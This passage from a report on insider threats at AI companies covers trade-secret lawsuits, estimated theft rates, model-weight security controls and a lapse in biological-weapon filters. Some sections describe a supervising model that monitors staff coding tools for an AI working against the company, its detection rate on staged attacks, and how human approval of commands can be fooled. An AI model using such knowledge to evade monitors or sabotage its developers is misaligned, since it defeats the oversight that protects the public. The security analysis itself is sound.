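Companies facing these suits often reply that the real aim is to hurt a competitor or frighten employees who might leave. OpenAI made this argument when it countersued Apple on November 27, 2026. It said Apple designed its employment practices to "trap" employees, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Countersues Apple For Stealing Trade Secrets* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI countersues Apple over allegations of stealing trade secrets* (2026) quotes OpenAI's claim that Apple "can accuse virtually any departing employee" and their new employer of theft. Apple denies the counterclaims.

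Apple's numbers partly support OpenAI's argument. More than 400 people have moved from Apple to OpenAI. Apple said in August that it had reason to believe at least 11 people besides Liu and Tan had kept or used its information, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*. Even if Apple is right about all 13, they are about 3% of those who moved. The rest may still hesitate to change jobs when they see former colleagues in court. But OpenAI's argument does not explain Liu's alleged downloads, because no employment practice at Apple could have trapped him into opening its files weeks after he left.

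OpenAI has made similar accusations. In October it told the court that a former employee had sent more than a hundred confidential files about an unreleased device to personal accounts before returning to Apple. Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple* reports OpenAI's allegation that the employee gave the information to Apple, which says it could not find any. A company that makes such claims may be both responding to a real loss of files and seeking an advantage over a rival. xAI had strong enough evidence against Li to win a restraining order, then made much the same claims against OpenAI, which is run by Musk's adversary Sam Altman, but could not connect OpenAI to the theft.

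Courts offer some protection against abusive lawsuits. Lin threw out the claims against OpenAI, Davila refused to let Apple look freely through OpenAI's research, and Oetken separated Cohen's copying from Palantir's attempt to keep her out of the industry. The Defend Trade Secrets Act also lets a judge make a company pay the other side's legal fees if it sued in bad faith. But these safeguards work slowly, and the delay that makes a suit useful against a thief also harms people who took nothing. Palantir asked Oetken to enforce its confidentiality agreements only against Cohen, yet Radha Jain spent the same 107 days away from her job while the court considered a non-compete that it then found Palantir probably could not enforce.

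## What the known cases can say about hidden thefts and about model weights

A theft from an AI company reaches court only if somebody notices it, traces it to a person and decides that a suit or prosecution is worth the publicity. Other thefts usually stay out of the public record. The known cases therefore show how insiders can steal, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens.

### How a theft becomes public

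If companies noticed half of all thefts, traced 80% of those to a person and took half of the traced thefts to court, one theft in five would become a case. These percentages are invented, and the real ones are unknown. No survey can directly measure the share of thefts that companies notice, because a company cannot report a theft it missed.

In a 2014 survey that CSO magazine ran with PwC, the US Secret Service and Carnegie Mellon University, American organisations said they had handled about three-quarters of insider incidents internally, without calling the police or going to court. Many of those incidents were probably minor, though, and a company is more likely to sue over a stolen chip design.

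A recent breach at Anthropic shows how a serious incident can stay out of court. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that a tip from outside the company alerted Anthropic to the breach in April 2026. A few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to get an access key and were using Anthropic's models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. The route had been open for several weeks, and Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning of it. Nobody took model weights or customer data. In what may be the same episode, SiliconANGLE (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that members of a private online forum had been using Mythos since the day Anthropic announced its limited release. No suit or prosecution has become public, so a count of court cases would leave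 this breach out.

Court records also overrepresent careless thieves such as Ding, who advertised what he had taken. The known delays between theft and discovery are too short on average, because they leave out thefts that nobody has discovered. If every theft took 19 months to notice, as Ding's did, the public record in December 2026 would contain none that began after May 2025. A count of thefts can also be too high, because accusations make news before a court has tested them. One that included Li and Alfozan might include people who stole nothing.

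Mandatory disclosure could reveal thefts that never reach court, but the rules in force in late 2026 cover few of them. California's SB 53 requires companies to report the theft of a frontier model's weights only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign state bought the weights and used them quietly, the company might never have to report the theft. The reports are confidential, although California must publish anonymised yearly summaries from 2027. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have, promise to tell the EU's AI Office about a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of establishing that it happened, but those reports are not public either.

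In a June policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) recommended counting any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident, even if no one is hurt. That rule would still not have covered Ding's theft, because he took designs for chips and data centres. For such thefts, outsiders depend mostly on what companies choose to reveal. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the company's 2025 safety rules, complains that OpenAI has declined to share security incidents in the past.

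### A theft rate from assumed figures

All the figures in this calculation are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic. Suppose that AI companies have accumulated 30,000 staff-years, for example by employing 10,000 people for three years, and that three thefts are known. The known rate is then one theft per 10,000 staff-years. If only one theft in five becomes known, there were about 15, and the true rate is one per 2,000 staff-years. At that rate, a company where 2,000 people have access to its secrets should expect about one theft a year, and one would become public every five years or so.

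Three known thefts are too few for a precise estimate. If thefts happen independently and at a steady rate, three known thefts are compatible with a long-run average of about 0.6 to 8.8 (a 95% interval). After the same correction for hidden thefts, the company with 2,000 people could expect anything from one theft every five years to about three a year. The guess that one in five thefts becomes known adds more uncertainty. If the right figure were one in 20, the company would have about four thefts a year.

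Now suppose that there was no known theft of model weights in the same 30,000 staff-years. Let *p* be the chance that a given person steals them in a given year. The chance of no thefts is then (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is close to *e*^(−30,000*p*). It falls to 5% when 30,000*p* is about 3, so *p* is about 1 in 10,000. This is an upper bound, because at any higher rate there would have been more than a 95% chance of at least one theft. Among 2,000 people, the bound is equivalent to one theft every five years, even if companies notice and disclose every theft. If only a share *s* of thefts surfaces, the bound rises to 3 ÷ (30,000 × *s*).

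| Share of weight thefts that surface | Upper bound per person per year | Upper bound among 2,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 in 10,000 | One every 5 years |
| Half | 1 in 5,000 | One every 2.5 years |
| One in five | 1 in 2,000 | One a year |
| One in 20 | 1 in 500 | Four a year |

The true rate may be far below these limits, even close to zero. But if one theft in five surfaces, the limit for weights is 1 in 2,000, the same as the estimate for thefts of all kinds. A clean record of this length would therefore not show that weights are safer than documents.

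The calculation also assumes that all 30,000 staff-years belong to people who could have copied the weights. If only a tenth do, the record covers 3,000 relevant staff-years, and the upper bound with perfect detection is 1 in 1,000 per person per year. A company that gives 200 people access to its weights again could not rule out one theft every five years. The record may also be a poor guide to the future, because a model that can find security flaws or speed up research is worth more to a thief than the models of 2023.

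No public case appears to show an employee of a leading AI company stealing the weights of one of its most advanced models. LLaMA seems to have leaked through an approved outsider, and OpenAI said in October that it had no indication Alfozan had taken weights.

### From stolen documents to stolen weights

Weights are much larger than documents, so a limit on transfer speed that would hardly have slowed Ding could make copying a model take weeks. If each of the 14,000 pages he transferred took up 100 kilobytes, all 1.4 gigabytes would take about 23 minutes to copy at one megabyte a second. A two-terabyte model would take 23 days. Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 risk report that it restricts the rate at which data can leave sensitive systems, so that copying "multi-terabyte model weights" takes longer and is easier to detect.

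Companies can also keep weights away from most of their staff. More than 160,000 people had access to many of the documents at issue in Ding's trial. At Anthropic, a second employee must approve any request for access to weights, only approved devices can connect to the systems that hold them, and technical controls stop anyone from saving them to storage outside the company's secure area. In plans from October 2024, Anthropic (2026) also described replacing permanent access with temporary permission and planting fake weights as traps. Nobody would have an ordinary reason to open a fake file, so the traps would avoid much of the difficulty Google had in finding Ding's uploads among billions of innocent events.

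A second approver is less of a safeguard if nearly every request is honest, because people stop looking closely. At Anthropic, for example, staff usually have to confirm unfamiliar commands before the company's coding tool, Claude Code, runs them. The company judged this review weak even against simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant, probably because reviewers almost never find anything malicious. An engineer who has already approved many of a colleague's access requests may be no more careful with the next one.

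These controls make weights harder to steal than documents, but weights are worth more to a buyer. RAND, an American research institute, calls them the "crown jewels" of an AI organisation because they are the product of its spending on data, algorithms and computing. Zhisuan would have needed years of engineering to use Google's designs, whereas a buyer with enough chips could test a stolen model within days. Weights lose value as newer models come out, so a thief has reason to sell quickly.

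A large enough payment can defeat deterrence altogether. Even if the company in the earlier example were certain to catch its engineer, the lost job and shares and the risk of prison would cost the engineer only $4 million on average. A government might offer more than that for a model that had cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. A company therefore needs controls that make its weights difficult to copy, however good its detection is.

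The known thefts of documents are better evidence about training methods than about model weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) examined the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems, some of which can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. RAND points out that a company can gather its weights in one place and guard them, but its insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads. Ding's uploads and the alleged recordings at OpenAI both involved such material. If an insider can take this material in minutes, methods are probably stolen more often than weights.

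### Misuse of a model inside the company

An employee can also do harm with a model without copying anything. They might use an internal version with weaker safeguards to look for flaws in a hospital's computers, or retrain it to favour their own interests. Limits on copying the weights do not prevent either kind of misuse.

Prosecutors might also find it harder to punish an employee who misuses a model without stealing it. The trade-secret crimes require someone to take or pass on a secret, and the main federal law against hacking may not apply either. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer did not break that law by searching a database he was entitled to use, even though he did it for money. An employee who gives an improper order to a model they are allowed to use may be in a similar position. The company could still dismiss the employee, and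 prosecutors could charge any attack that followed.

Court cases give little evidence of how common such misuse is, but Anthropic has published a more useful account of a failure in its own safeguards. From May 2025 to April 2026, its filters against biological and chemical weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside firms had vetted these people, but Anthropic concluded that many of the firms could not have screened out even the less capable attackers it worries about, and that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job at one of them. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the logging that would have sent suspicious exchanges to a reviewer.

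After discovering the gap, Anthropic had one of its models read every message people had sent in that period and flag harmful biological content. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming, in which people are paid to try to make a model misbehave. Staff read those 62 and 30 random red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of the conversations could have had a harmless or a harmful purpose.

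This is better evidence than a list of court cases because Anthropic searched everyone's messages instead of waiting for somebody to be caught. Assuming the search would have caught any misuse, the method used above for stolen weights gives an upper bound on the misuse rate of 3 in 50,000 people, or about 1 in 17,000, over the 11 months. So poor vetting does not seem to have led to much harm in biology, the only subject the search covered.

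The result is much weaker evidence about employees. The Next Web does not mention anyone reading the 757 transcripts from Anthropic's own teams. Together with red-teaming, those teams accounted for 95% of what the model flagged. A request for help with a weapon would normally stand out more than an engineer opening a file, but it does not stand out when it comes from someone whose job is to make such requests.

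Anthropic began routinely monitoring its staff's coding tools to catch an AI system working against the company, rather than dishonest staff. According to the February report, a supervising model checked at least 10% of the code edits and commands for more than 90% of employees. It raised about 10,000 alarms a week. Software filtered and summarised them, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. The model caught between 91% and 100% of staged attacks in tests, but those attacks imitated a misbehaving AI, and a dishonest engineer might act quite differently.

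This coverage also had gaps. A fairly small minority of employees had opted out, for example because they used the tool with customers' data, which the monitoring could not yet keep private enough. At the end of August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its advanced AI agents.

Ding's case is relevant to internal misuse because a log of an employee's requests to a model, like Google's record of Ding's uploads, is of little use if nobody reads it. But the case is a poor guide to motive. Ding, and allegedly the engineers in the lawsuits, wanted money or an advantage in a new job, whereas a person who wanted to cause harm with a model might care little about losing shares or a career.

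### What the companies promise about insiders

Companies' promises about insiders draw heavily on *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND. It describes five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the highest-priority operations of the most capable states, and five security levels to match. It puts insiders in the third class, alongside organised cybercriminals. The report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack weights, according to a page of the same title from Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. RAND urged companies to cut the number of people authorised to access weights, set up insider threat programmes and hire outsiders to stage realistic attacks. Its 2026 report on insights extends this approach, with 44 kinds of attack and five new security levels.

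Anthropic has been the most explicit about which insiders its protections are not meant to stop. Its standard for its more capable models is AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). For this standard, the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* promised strong controls against "basic" insiders, meaning people with no access to systems that process weights. It left out the people best placed to steal a model, who are insiders compromised by a state and "sophisticated" insiders, meaning those who have permanent access to such systems or can request it for a limited time. A person can count as sophisticated just by having a job that gives them this access.

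Anthropic's reasons for leaving these insiders outside its standard have changed. In 2025 it argued that protection against them was not warranted. It was worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards to make weapons, and it thought they were more likely to get one by tricking the public version than through a theft by one of a few employees. That holds if the thief sells to a single buyer, but a thief who posted the weights online, as somebody did with LLaMA, would give everyone a copy without safeguards. By February 2026 Anthropic was giving a plainer reason, that defending against sophisticated insiders requires security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". They remain outside the standard, although controls such as the second approver still hinder them.

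The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* recommends an industry-wide standard for when AI could replace a company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. Under it, a developer should be able to show that even malicious employees with the highest level of access, including the chief executive, could not use its systems to cause a catastrophe much more easily than they otherwise could. Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard alone. It plans to keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for signs of trouble, including "concerning behavior by insiders", whether human or AI. It also plans research into defences against the best-resourced attackers, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* records that two such projects had begun by April.

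Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers insiders at a lower level of risk. For models that could greatly help with weapons, cyberattacks or mass manipulation, the April version recommends "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's second level with added protection against insiders and well-funded criminals. This "may include" a dedicated insider risk team and background checks for people with sensitive access. For AI that substantially speeds up AI research, Google recommends a third level, which may include measures to stop any one person from accessing the weights alone. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, supports the higher standard but concludes that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with limited outside accountability.

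Google is more confident about misuse by staff than the evidence allows. It states that baseline controls, such as background checks and restricted access, deal effectively with the risk of insiders misusing models in those three areas, and that it needs no further measures for now. It publishes no figures to support this. Ding had passed Google's hiring process and had legitimate access to the documents he copied. His case is a reason to ask how the company would know whether its controls prevent misuse of models, though it does not prove Google wrong, because his offence was stealing documents.

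OpenAI's commitments are changing. In 2023 it said it was investing in safeguards against insiders and did not share the weights of unreleased models outside OpenAI and Microsoft, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before release if a model's dangerous abilities reach "High". If they reach "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development, when insiders may be the only people able to use the model. Safeguards during development now matter more. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI thought an upcoming system might have reached a critical level in cybersecurity and was rewriting the framework. The commentary on the 2025 version called for OpenAI to name the attackers it did and did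 not expect to withstand, as Anthropic does.

California now requires the largest developers to publish their approach to protecting unreleased weights from both insiders and outsiders, but publishing an approach does not show whether it works. Google says it tests its security by staging attacks, and Anthropic's 2024 plans included simulated attacks by insiders. Neither company appears to have published how often trusted employees succeeded in taking the weights when asked to try.
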